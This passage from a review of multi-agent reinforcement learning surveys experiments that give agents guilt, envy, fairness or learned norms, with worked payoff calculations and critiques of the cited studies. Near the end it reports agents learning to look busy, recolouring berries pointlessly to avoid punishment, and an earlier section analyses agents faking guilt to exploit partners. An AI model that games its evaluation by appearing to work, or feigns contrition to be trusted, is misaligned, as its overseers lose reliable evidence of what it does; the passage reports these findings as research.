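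Emote had about half as many quarantines to hand out as Penalty, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing some of the punishment with emotions, not of adding emotions to it. It therefore doesn't show that guilt did harm. It is also unclear why more agents died. In both societies, at least 95% of infected agents were staying at home by the end, so the difference may have arisen earlier, while agents were still spreading the disease.

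Surprisingly, agents in Primitive, who never received disapproval, got vaccinated more than twice as often as those in Penalty, Tell and Emote. The norm may have deterred agents from getting vaccinated, probably because the clinic counts as a public place. An agent who looks ill breaks the norm by going there, and even a healthy agent has a 20% chance of looking ill to whoever sees it. Primitive still had the most deaths, because only 61% of its infected agents stayed at home.

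Nest did best on every measure. It differs from Emote only in the hints, so this comparison is cleaner than the others, and the effect is large, with deaths falling from 29.10% in Emote to 2.08% in Nest. But the comparison shows little about the effect of guilt, because agents in both societies have it and no society had the hints without it.

Punishment alone was enough to get the isolation norm past the usual 90% threshold, since 96% of infected agents in Penalty stayed at home. The threshold may have been easier to reach because Tzeng and colleagues, for efficiency, had the agents share policy parameters, so what one agent learned was available to all. In a real population, people have to reach agreement separately, and some learn sooner than others. Such differences in learning speed killed many of the patient agents in the queue.

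### What the hint formula does

The hints work through reward shaping. The formula in the paper is

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Φ is the potential, which Tzeng and colleagues set according to the sanction the agent has been led to expect. The discount rate γ is 0.9. The new element is κ, the probability that the sanction will follow, which is 0.5 for an explicit warning and 0.3 for a hint.

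Without κ, this would be the look-ahead advice described earlier, whose effects cancel out along any path. They don't cancel when κ is below 1. Suppose the café has a potential of −1 for Becka and everywhere else has 0. When she goes there, she receives 0.9 × 0.3 × (−1) − 0 = −0.27. When she leaves, she receives 0 − (−1) = +1, which counts as 0.9 because it comes one step later. The visit adds a total of 0.63, or 0.7γ, to her reward.

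| Version of the formula | On going in | On leaving, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with κ = 1 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |
| As printed, for a warning (κ = 0.5) | −0.45 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| As printed, for a hint (κ = 0.3) | −0.27 | +0.90 | +0.63 |
| With κ = 0.3 applied to both terms | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |

The bonus goes in the wrong direction. It rewards Becka for doing something that others disapprove of, and it is larger than the 0.5 she loses in guilt. It is also larger for a vague hint than for a clear warning. Over a longer path, with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, the extra reward adds up to

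−Φ₀ − (1 − κ)(γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + …)

The second part is zero only if κ is 1 or the later potentials cancel. Otherwise, each later visit to a disapproved place adds reward, and each later visit to an approved place takes some away. The theorem guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same therefore doesn't apply.

These conclusions follow from the equation as printed, but the code may differ from it. In Nest, 99% of infected agents stayed at home, which suggests that the code does differ or that other rewards outweigh the bonus. The accompanying text also describes a hint as a possible sanction with 30% of the weight of a real one, which sounds more like a plain penalty of 0.3.

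The difference affects how Nest's results can be interpreted. If the code applies κ to both terms, and the agents add the potential back when they choose actions, the hints leave the best policy unchanged and can only have helped agents find it. If the code only subtracts 0.3, the hints work like a small fine and can change which policy is best. The hint does not weaken with experience in either case, unlike the prior belief in belief reward shaping, which Tzeng and colleagues cite when they explain reward shaping. An agent that had visited the café a hundred times without punishment would still expect a sanction with the same probability.

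### Caring about other people's outcomes

Guilt about a norm is not the only reason to obey it. Somebody might wear a mask just because they don't want others to fall ill. Psychologists measure this kind of concern as social value orientation, which they represent as an angle θ:

reward = own outcome × cos θ + average outcome of the others × sin θ

An agent with an angle of 0° is selfish and counts only its own outcome. At 45° it gives equal weight to its own outcome and others' outcomes, and at 90° it counts only others' outcomes. An agent at −45° is competitive and gains from others' losses.

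Tzeng built this formula into Fleur, a design for Q-learning agents that meet in pairs and decide whether to wear a mask. When an infected agent meets a healthy one, the mask makes no difference to the infected agent, but it gives the healthy one +1 instead of −1.

| Orientation of the infected agent | Angle | Reward with a mask | Reward without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | −1 |
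| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Selfish | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Agents who like or dislike masks also get 0.5 for acting on their preference. Emotions about the norm are worth only 0.1. Tzeng describes these emotions as approval for wearing a mask and disapproval for not wearing one, but the printed payoffs also include +0.1 when neither agent wears one.

Tzeng trained societies of 40 agents for 500,000 steps. Compliance with the mask norm was 70.25% in the prosocial society, 69.70% in the altruistic one, 65.10% in the selfish one and 54.08% in the competitive one. In a society with equal numbers of all four types, it was 63.40%. The prosocial and altruistic societies also had the highest average payoffs, at 0.57 and 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the selfish society. However, about a third of their members acted against their own preference about masks, compared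 with 27% of selfish agents.

Caring about others produced only a modest gain, because a selfish agent already has a good reason to wear a mask when its partner is infected. No society came close to the 90% that Tzeng uses elsewhere as the threshold for a norm. One likely reason is that a mask benefits nobody when two healthy agents meet, so agents that dislike masks have no reason to wear one.

Unlike guilt, social value orientation leads an agent to keep a norm when doing so helps somebody and drop it when it doesn't. This makes the agent more flexible than one with a fixed penalty, and it needs no list of exceptions. But the agent has no reason to respect a rule as such, or to treat going without a mask as a violation. The formula also isn't specific to norms. Apart from the effect of the 0.1 for emotions, the agents would behave the same way if nobody had announced a rule about masks.

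### Emotions that change the policy

People's social value orientation is fairly stable, but their generosity also varies with how they feel. *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri, 2023) combines social value orientation with integral emotions, which arise from the decision at hand, such as annoyance at a bad offer.

Collins and colleagues started from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often turn down small offers. Collins and colleagues cite a study by Straub and Murnighan in which people rejected small offers just as often when they didn't know that another participant had divided the money. In a study by Pillutla and colleagues, people who had rejected a small offer were more likely to be spiteful to new partners later. Both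 findings suggest that people reject small offers more out of wounded pride than to enforce a norm of fairness. If so, anger is a less accurate sanction than Tzeng's simulations assume, because angry people can also punish those who have broken no rule.

In the simulation, 300 agents play a trading game in random pairs. Each agent has to cross a small board of coloured tiles towards a goal and needs a chip of the matching colour for every tile. One agent proposes a swap of chips, and the other accepts or refuses. By default, an altruistic agent looks for the best swap for its partner, a selfish agent looks for the best swap for itself, and a cooperative agent looks for the swap with the highest total for the pair.

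Each agent also has an emotional state between −1 and 1. It rises by half a point when the agent reaches its goal and falls by half a point when it doesn't. At 0, the agent follows its usual policy. At −0.5, there is a 50% chance that it acts spitefully and tries to get as far ahead of its partner as it can. At −1, it always does. A positive state makes it aim for equal scores in the same way. (The printed formulas for ranking proposals seem to have the two moods the wrong way round, since the one for a good mood would select the most unequal swap.)

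In a society with equal numbers of all three types, emotions left the average score almost unchanged (15.66 with them and 15.86 without) but made the scores much more equal. Altruists' scores rose from 9.27 to 14.02, selfish agents' scores fell from 21.79 to 17.24, and the standard deviation fell from 32% of the average to 8.5%. Altruists who kept losing started to defend themselves, and selfish agents who kept winning became more generous. In two of the other three societies that Collins and colleagues tried, emotions slightly lowered the average score.

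Some of this equality probably follows from the design. All three types switch to the same two emotional policies, so they behave more alike as they become more emotional. Comparing emotional agents with agents that switch policies at random would show how much the emotions contribute, but the study compares them only with agents that never switch.

The agents in this model follow fixed rules and learn nothing, and their emotions don't serve as rewards. The emotions depend on how well the agents do in the game, not on whether anyone kept a norm. The study is therefore evidence that emotions can help regulate a group, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce them.

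### What the designers supply

The designers supply the norm, so Tzeng's agents don't have to discover it. The agents also have no way to object to it, even if it keeps them away from the clinic.

The agents are also always honest about their emotions and read each other's perfectly, even in the pandemic, where they often misjudge each other's health. If they instead mistook disapproval for approval, and the reverse, with probability q, a signal worth 0.5 would average only 0.5 × (1 − 2q). At q = 0.25 it would lose half its strength, and at q = 0.5 it would carry no information.

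Tzeng and colleagues chose the size of each reward, κ, by trial. They report that the trends in their results stayed the same when they changed the parameters, but they give no figures for this. Becka's example shows why such figures would be useful. She goes shopping with a guilt penalty of 0.5, but with a penalty above 1.5, guilt alone would keep her at home.

More recent work still relies on hand-written rules. Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes reinforcement learning agents that penalise themselves when they could have helped another agent but did not. The penalty, which Collins compares to guilt or regret, is based on the idea that people often feel responsible for helping when it involves little effort or risk. In a simulation where agents had to find food to survive, agents with this penalty learned the best cooperative strategies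 from less experience than ordinary learners.

Collins's study is closer to the original claim than most of the earlier studies, because its agents learn from an internal penalty for not meeting a responsibility. But Collins designed the environment so that, under some settings, sharing left each agent better off than looking after itself. In those settings, guilt may only have helped the agents learn sooner what was already in their interest. Collins plans to vary how much agents gain from sharing and says that the findings need further testing.

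For now, Collins has to specify for each environment when an agent should have helped. Collins plans to replace these rules with empowerment, an estimate of how much influence an agent has over what happens next. An agent might then detect that another agent is stuck, even if no rule covers that situation, but the designer would still have to decide how large the guilt penalty should be for not helping.

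## Deep learning experiments with guilt, envy and fairness in the reward

In the simulated societies, designers wrote a rule about queues or masks and penalized agents for breaking it. Another approach drops the rule and lowers an agent's reward when results are unequal. Guilt is the penalty for getting more than others, and envy is the penalty for getting less. Most experiments of this kind use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates, so agents can learn from images of a game that has too many states to list.

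### Inequity aversion

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for this dislike in 1999, and others have used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games about sharing money. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. With N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

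where rᵢ is its reward from the game and the sums run over the other agents j. The first sum is envy, with weight α, and the second is guilt, with weight β. The e terms are smoothed rewards, which each agent updates at every step:

e ← γλe + r

Here γ is the discount rate, and λ helps set how quickly past rewards fade. Without smoothing, an agent would be penalized for guilt when it ate an apple and for envy when another agent ate one a moment later, even if both ate equally often.

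Suppose agents A, B and C have smoothed rewards of 4, 2 and 0, γλ is 0.9, and A now eats an apple worth 1 point. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, so with three agents, each point of envy subtracts 5/2 = 2.5 from an agent's reward and each point of guilt subtracts 0.05/2 = 0.025.

| Agent | New smoothed reward | Envy | Guilt | Reward it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
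| A | 0.9 × 4 + 1 = 4.6 | 0 | 0.025 × (2.8 + 4.6) = 0.185 | 1 − 0.185 = 0.815 |
| B | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 2.5 × 2.8 = 7 | 0.025 × 1.8 = 0.045 | −7.045 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 × (4.6 + 1.8) = 16 | 0 | −16 |

A's guilt is small at each step, but it recurs until the gap has faded. For an agent that stays ahead of everybody, one apple adds 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 of guilt in total, ignoring discounting, so the apple is worth only half as much. With γλ at 0.95, the total would be 1 and the apple would be worth nothing. The strength of guilt therefore depends on γλ, which sets how long past rewards keep counting, as well as on β.

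Envy gives agents a reason to punish. In both of the main games, an agent can fire a beam that takes 50 points from whoever it hits, but the agent loses 1 point by firing. If B had hit A in the same step, A's smoothed reward would have dropped to −45.4 and B's to 0.8. B would then have had no envy, 1.175 of guilt and a 1-point loss from firing, for a total of −2.175. That is much better than the −7.045 it got without firing. A selfish agent in B's place would only have lost a point by firing.

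### Guilt cleans rivers and envy protects orchards

The first game, Cleanup, is a public goods dilemma. Five agents eat apples, which don't grow when the river is too dirty, as it is at the start. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples. The second game, Harvest, is a commons dilemma. At each step, an eaten apple has a 0.5% chance of growing back if one other apple is nearby, 2% if two are and 5% if three or more are. It never grows back if none are nearby, so greedy agents can permanently destroy an orchard.

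Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the cooperation problem and envy didn't help. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned a lot of waste, and the group collected plenty of apples. In Harvest, guilt improved results slightly and envy improved them much more, even when only one agent in five was envious.

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what an agent can do about each feeling. In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to get rid of guilt is to clean, because this gives the others apples to eat. In Harvest, a guilty agent has to hold back, and whether this narrows the gap in rewards depends on where the apples are, so the signal is too noisy to learn from. An envious agent in Harvest fines whoever is eating fast, which discourages overeating when and where it happens. In Cleanup, however, fining an agent that doesn't clean the river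 doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

They also delayed the internal reward, and its benefit disappeared. A late penalty takes away roughly as many points as a prompt one, so the change in payoffs can't fully explain the benefit. Part of it must come from timing. An orchard is ruined long after the greedy act, whereas guilt or envy brings a penalty soon after it. In this respect, guilt and envy resemble the thirst penalty in Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid world, which helped an agent with limited foresight.

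Envy kept the orchard alive but wasted many points. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient. They note that people in laboratory games also waste a lot on punishment.

The envious agents learned whom to fine, so their behaviour is better evidence of judging others than the hard-coded reactions in Tzeng's queue. But their envy lowers their reward whenever another agent is ahead, however it got there. An agent that had eaten a lot from a healthy part of the orchard would lower it as much as one that had taken the last apple from a dying part. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that agents who punish may spare each other to avoid retaliation, a reason that has little to do with who deserves a fine.

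The guilt in this formula would be more accurately called "discomfort at being better off". In a small extra game, two agents sat in separate rooms, and the agent on the left started with twice as many apples. It could press a button that gave the other agent more apples and lose none of its own. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones did. In another version, they gave away apples they could have eaten, much as people often share money with a stranger in an experiment. Yet the agent on the left had done nothing wrong to get its extra apples. Conversely, an agent that pushed into a queue and gained nothing by it would have no guilt under this formula. The formula leaves out rules, responsibility and others' expectations, all of which matter to guilt in people.

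### Guessing how well others are doing

The agents in these experiments could read everyone's reward, which people can't do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this advantage. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies what it has learned to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The agents still need access to each other's observations and actions during training.

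The study also tests inequity aversion again, using a more recent learning algorithm and eight training runs for each method. In its version of Cleanup, the most productive group consisted of agents that added the others' true rewards to their own. Together they ate 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards produced about 12% less, but each took roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

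These agents did better than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Agents that saw the true rewards and had a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating altogether. The successful agents avoided this because they added an estimate of what the other agent would earn next. The same addition ruined cooperation when agents could see only part of the map, because they then compared estimates based on different views and reacted to reward gaps that didn't exist.

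The results in the orchard game conflict with the earlier ones. Inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards had an average group return of −1,935, because they either almost stopped harvesting or kept fining each other. The second study doesn't refute the first, since the two used different maps, group sizes and learning algorithms, but it suggests that envy can't be relied on to protect a commons without careful tuning.

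In a third game, Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever before the other two can leave and earn 10 each, so the group can make 17. With every method that solved the game, the same agents pulled the lever each time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a running record of who had been ahead in past rounds. The agents shared the lever-pulling more evenly, but the group made only about a quarter of the possible total because the agents had no signal of whose turn it was. Taking turns was also the norm that a reward without memory could not express, and a general dislike of inequality seems to be a poor substitute for it.

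### Combining altruism with fairness

Agents that only add up rewards don't care who gets them. Agents that only compare rewards may be content when everybody has nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* combines the two motives in one formula, here for two agents:

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight an agent gives to itself. When ρ is 1, the result is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports tests in Cleanup with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Dividing 10 apples between two agents illustrates the effect of these values.

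| Own apples | Other's apples | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | With fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.68 |

Giving everything away scores highest under the weighted sum, whereas the fairness term makes the equal split best. A fairness term is thus one way round the earlier problem that no weighted sum would make the shop manager's compromise between speed and fairness the best option.

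The agents apply the formula to the returns they expect, not to past rewards, so an agent about to benefit from a clean river doesn't count as poor. In a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents became regular cleaners in 9 of 10 runs. Inequity-averse agents did so in 2 runs and selfish agents in none. The group's reward per step was 0.31, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. The paper appeared in 2026 but carries a 2022 conference reference, so the experiments may be older.

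These results come from two agents that learned together with the same motives. Each weighted the other's outcome more than twice as heavily as its own, which would be dangerous with a selfish partner. The agents also tended not to punish free riders.

Designers still have to choose α and ρ. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) instead infers the reward from recorded games. A program scores each game by how well the group withstands and recovers from disruptions, then looks for a reward that ranks the games in the same order. Agents trained on a mixture of this learned reward and their individual rewards exhausted a shared supply of apples less often. The designer no longer sets the weights directly but has to define what counts as a good outcome for the group.

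### When the payoffs change

A fixed penalty can become too small when the payoffs change. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt had to exceed 2, but it would have to exceed 20 if every payoff were ten times larger.

Inequity aversion copes better with this in principle, because guilt grows with the gap between the players. With T for a lone defector, S for its victim and R for mutual cooperation, guilt reduces the defector's payoff to T − β(T − S). Cooperating with a cooperator is then better if

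β > (T − R)/(T − S)

Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change this ratio.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, nevertheless found that inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate both before and after a change in the scale of the rewards. In their game R is −1, T is 0 and S is −3, so β has to be above 1/3. They set it to 0.05, the value that had worked for Hughes and colleagues in games where guilt builds up over many steps. At that value a defector's payoff falls from 0 to −0.15, which is still better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Their comparison shows that a guilt weight may not transfer from one game to another, but it's a weak test of whether guilt with a suitable weight can produce cooperation.

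In their own method, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose a defector with a reward of 0 reports to a victim with an average of −3. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. Because the exchange swaps their payoffs, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does.

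In tests over 20 runs, cooperation held up when rewards grew gradually, shrank or jumped. It dipped when rewards fell close to zero, then recovered. Because the adjustment depends on messages from others, it works more like compensation than guilt. It also requires agents to reply honestly, and Altmann and colleagues accept that an agent sending false replies could impose undeserved penalties on others.

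### A norm against betraying cooperators

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave learning agents several kinds of moral reward. Some depended on consequences, such as how much the two players earned together, and others on norms or virtues. Pairs of agents with the same or different rewards played repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

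The most instructive reward for studying norms is a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. An agent needs to remember only the last round to apply it. In a later version of the game by Tennant and colleagues, the state consists of both players' previous moves. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting brings the penalty only if the other player cooperated in the previous round.

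With these payoffs, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current round. A penalty above 1 therefore makes even a short-sighted agent cooperate after its partner has cooperated. The agent still defects after its partner has defected, so it plays tit for tat, copying its partner's last move.

That gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. A partner that always defects gets 4 at most once and then 1 per round. One that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 0 and 4 in turn, an average of 2, while steady cooperation earns 3 per round. Alternating earns less than steady cooperation because 2R is greater than T + S, the third inequality in the definition of a social dilemma. Unconditional guilt gives a partner no such reason, since the partner can keep defecting without changing the guilty agent's behaviour.

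The conditional norm can't start cooperation by itself. Two short-sighted agents that begin by defecting never incur the penalty, so they go on defecting. If one of them cooperates by accident, the two take turns exploiting each other. Cooperation lasts only if both cooperate at once. Agents that look further ahead or keep experimenting can escape these patterns more easily.

A year later, the same researchers mixed agents with different moral rewards in larger populations and let them choose their partners. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that certain types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards more cooperative behaviour. The arithmetic above is one possible explanation, but it could also happen because agents can avoid bad partners.

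Agents can also behave this way without a moral reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that start by cooperating, respond to exploitation and later try to return to cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), even populations of short-sighted, purely selfish agents avoided settling into permanent defection when some of them learned faster than others. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect.

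### Whether guilt survives selection

All of these experiments give agents the rewards from the start. If successful types multiply, or if owners can switch guilt off, guilty agents also have to do well enough to remain in the population. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and found that guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

A simplified calculation in the supplement to their paper shows part of the reason. In a large group where a share s of the agents cooperate, a defector's lead over the group's average is s times the short-term gain from defecting, so defectors feel less guilt when fewer agents cooperate. If guilt has weight w, it outweighs the gain only when w × s is greater than 1. At w = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating.

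Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues have studied whether guilt can survive since 2017, using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. Each agent counts its own defections. When the count passes a threshold, the agent feels guilty and gives up some of its payoff to relieve the guilt, for example by apologising or punishing itself. Agents without guilt outcompeted agents that atoned whether or not their partner did. Cooperation could spread when agents refused to atone unless a partner who had defected also atoned.

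A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two players play 10 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both defect in the first round. A guilty player then gives up 3 points to atone and cooperates for the other nine rounds. A conditionally guilty player first checks whether its partner will atone, and keeps defecting if it won't.

| Type of player | Against its own type | Against a player without guilt | What the player without guilt gets |
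|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unconditional guilt | 1 − 3 + 27 = 25 | 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 | 1 + 45 = 46 |
| Conditional guilt | 25 | 10 | 10 |

Unconditional guilt can't spread among players without it, because a player with guilt would earn −2 while the others earn 10. It can't persist once everyone has it either, because a single player without guilt would earn 46 while everybody else earns 25. Players with conditional guilt lose nothing against players without guilt and gain 15 when they meet each other. This works as long as atoning lowers a player's payoff by less than 18, which is what each player gains from nine rounds of cooperation.

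Checking whether a partner feels guilty takes effort, which may also lower an agent's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 1.5 per partner, conditional guilt does better than no guilt only when more than 10% of encounters are with others who have conditional guilt. Meeting mostly neighbours helps conditional guilt, since similar types can then cluster. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han later compared guilt that takes account of the partner with guilt that doesn't, which lowers the payoff less. They found that both could survive under a wider range of payoff losses in networks than in fully mixed populations.

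Conditional guilt creates another problem. Once everybody atones, players who check earn 23.5, while those who don't earn 25. If players who don't check take over, a newcomer without guilt can earn 46 again. So conditional guilt protects a population only while enough of its members keep checking.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) simulated 100 agents that share resources. Selection removed self-sacrifice here too. Among agents that could not learn, the most self-sacrificing were more likely to die and so left fewer offspring. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only marginally better than agents that learned nothing.

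### Pretending to feel guilty

If agents cooperate with those who show guilt, an agent can gain by faking guilt. Suppose a player in the same game apologises after every defection and then defects again, and its conditionally guilty partner accepts each apology. If apologising doesn't reduce its payoff, the faker gets 1 + 9 × 5 = 46, as much as it would get from an unconditionally guilty partner. If each apology reduces its payoff by g, the faker gets 46 − 10g, while an honest player who apologises once gets 28 − g. Faking is worse when g is greater than 2, which is the extra payoff per round from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with one.

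Each act of atonement lowers the payoff by the same amount for both players, but only the faker has to atone repeatedly, which makes the signal informative. Conditional guilt is therefore stable in this example if atoning lowers the payoff by between 2 and 18. A smaller reduction could be enough if the partner stopped accepting apologies after the second defection.

An internal penalty for guilt can't work as a signal between learning agents, because other agents can't observe it and it doesn't lower the agent's score in the game. To signal guilt, an agent would have to act on it, for example by giving back what it took.

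### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishment can protect cooperators, but whoever punishes gives up some reward. In Harvest, one envious agent was enough to protect the orchard for all five. If its fines raised everyone's return from 100 to 150, but fining reduced its own return by 20, it would end up with 130 and the others with 150. Everyone would be better off, but the punisher would gain least. Its envy made punishing worthwhile in terms of its internal reward, but not its score in the game.

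Whether the envious agent survives depends on the comparison used to select agents. If agents copy the most successful member of their own group, they copy the four who didn't punish, and the orchard eventually loses its protection. If owners ask whether they would be better off without the envious agent, they keep it, because 130 is more than 100. Competition between groups would also favour groups with an envious agent.

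The same distinction applies to Perera and colleagues' household energy agents. When only one of two households used such an agent, the other benefited more if the relationship was likely to end soon, but both still paid less than if neither had.

Punishers lose less reward as punishment succeeds, because agents that expect a fine stop doing what would bring one. Once the loss is small, it might be easy to share or compensate. The very large fines in the original Harvest experiment suggest that envious learners don't reach this point automatically, since envy keeps lowering their reward as long as any other agent is ahead.

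### Choosing partners

An agent often gives up less reward by leaving a partner that betrays it than by punishing that partner. Suppose cooperators earn 3 a round and leave anyone who betrays them. An exploiter earns 5 and then has to find a new partner. If the search takes even one round in which it earns nothing, it averages at most 2.5 and would earn more by cooperating. If new partners are always available and know nothing of its past, it earns 5 every round, and leaving it only means that it exploits someone else. Partner choice therefore works best in small communities or where reputations spread.

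Reputations are hard to interpret, though, because a considerate agent and a selfish one that fears losing its partner may act the same way. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how much an observer can infer from behaviour when each agent weighs its own reward against others'. They proved that an observer who watches only one group can't identify the agents' rewards, even knowing how altruistic each agent is. Many rewards would explain the same behaviour, and they differ by exactly the potential-based terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Watching the same agents in several groups can remove most of this ambiguity if the groups lead to different enough situations. A prospective partner would thus learn more from how an agent treated several companions than from a long record with one.

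## Deep learning experiments in which agents learn what others approve of

In the experiments with guilt, envy and fairness, the designers decided what an agent should dislike. Some researchers have instead built agents that have to find out what others approve of, as a newcomer to a human group does. These agents learn from other agents' punishments, a carer's rewards, a children's comic, or watching how others behave.

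### Learning from punishments that everyone can see

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, assume that everybody knows who punishes whom. Their agents can fire a beam at any agent within range. Firing counts as disapproval, and passing up a chance to fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of these choices and of what the agent making each choice could see at the time.

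Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and estimates the probability that an agent would fire. The agent then gets an internal reward for its own punishing:

- +α if it fires when the classifier's estimate is 0.5 or more
- −β if it fires when the estimate is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't fire

Agents here get internal reward only for punishing the same behaviour as the group does, which is almost the reverse of Tzeng's queue, where the internal reward was for an agent's own good conduct. They have no guilt, and they comply because being hit lowers their reward from the game. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent for 25 steps.

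The classifier can turn a weak tendency into a rule. During training, punished and unpunished cases have equal total weight, although unpunished ones are far more common. Suppose agents have had 1,000 chances to fire at grey agents and 1,000 to fire at red ones, and fired at grey agents 30 times and red ones 10 times. Grey agents make up 75% of the punished cases and 49.5% of the unpunished ones. A well-trained classifier would give grey agents a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.495) = 0.60 and red agents a score of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.505) = 0.33. From then on, every agent gains reward for firing at grey agents and loses reward for firing at red ones, even though agents had left grey ones alone 97% of the time.

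Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share an orchard with 384 places for red, green or blue berries. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the orchard they occupy, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one. All other berries are worth 1, so no agent prefers blue. An agent takes on the colour of the last berry it planted and may turn grey when it eats, so most grey agents leave the planting to others.

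The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither, so the agents have to settle on one kind and then share the work of removing it.

The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier and no internal reward. Over 20 runs of the orchard game and 10 of the river game, groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour or one kind of pollution. They also earned more than the baseline groups, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. They fired the beam about as often as the baseline groups in the orchard and more often at the river, so the improvement must have come from how they used it.

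In further tests in the river game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, though still better than the comparison group. Setting both α and β to 0.9 instead of 1 and 2 lowered returns slightly. An apple is worth 1 point, so with a penalty of 0.9 an agent could still gain by firing at an innocent rival to get its apple.

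The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When it didn't, returns rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop free riding, nobody punishes free riders any more, and the classifier may forget that the group disapproves of them. Another is that agents go on hitting cooperators by accident, and the classifier learns to label cooperation as disapproved of. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but then an agent can't learn about later changes in what its group approves of.

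These agents learn whom to punish, as the envious agents in Harvest did, but their motive to punish with the group is built in. There is less evidence that they could apply a norm to new cases, because the classifier takes only a single image as input and relies on the colours the designers gave planters and free riders. A classifier that had learned to associate grey agents with disapproval couldn't identify free riders in a game where they looked like everybody else.

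The agents also learned to look busy to avoid punishment. In an earlier version of the orchard, they kept recolouring berries after the work had become pointless, so that others wouldn't mistake them for free riders. The designers then changed the game so that agents in a nearly uniform orchard rarely turned grey.

### Pointless rules as practice

Punishing takes skill, since an agent has to notice an offender, get close enough and aim. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents learn these skills sooner if their group has a pointless rule as well as a useful one. They reported this in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), published in a journal as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

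In the experiment, eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which kind is poisonous.

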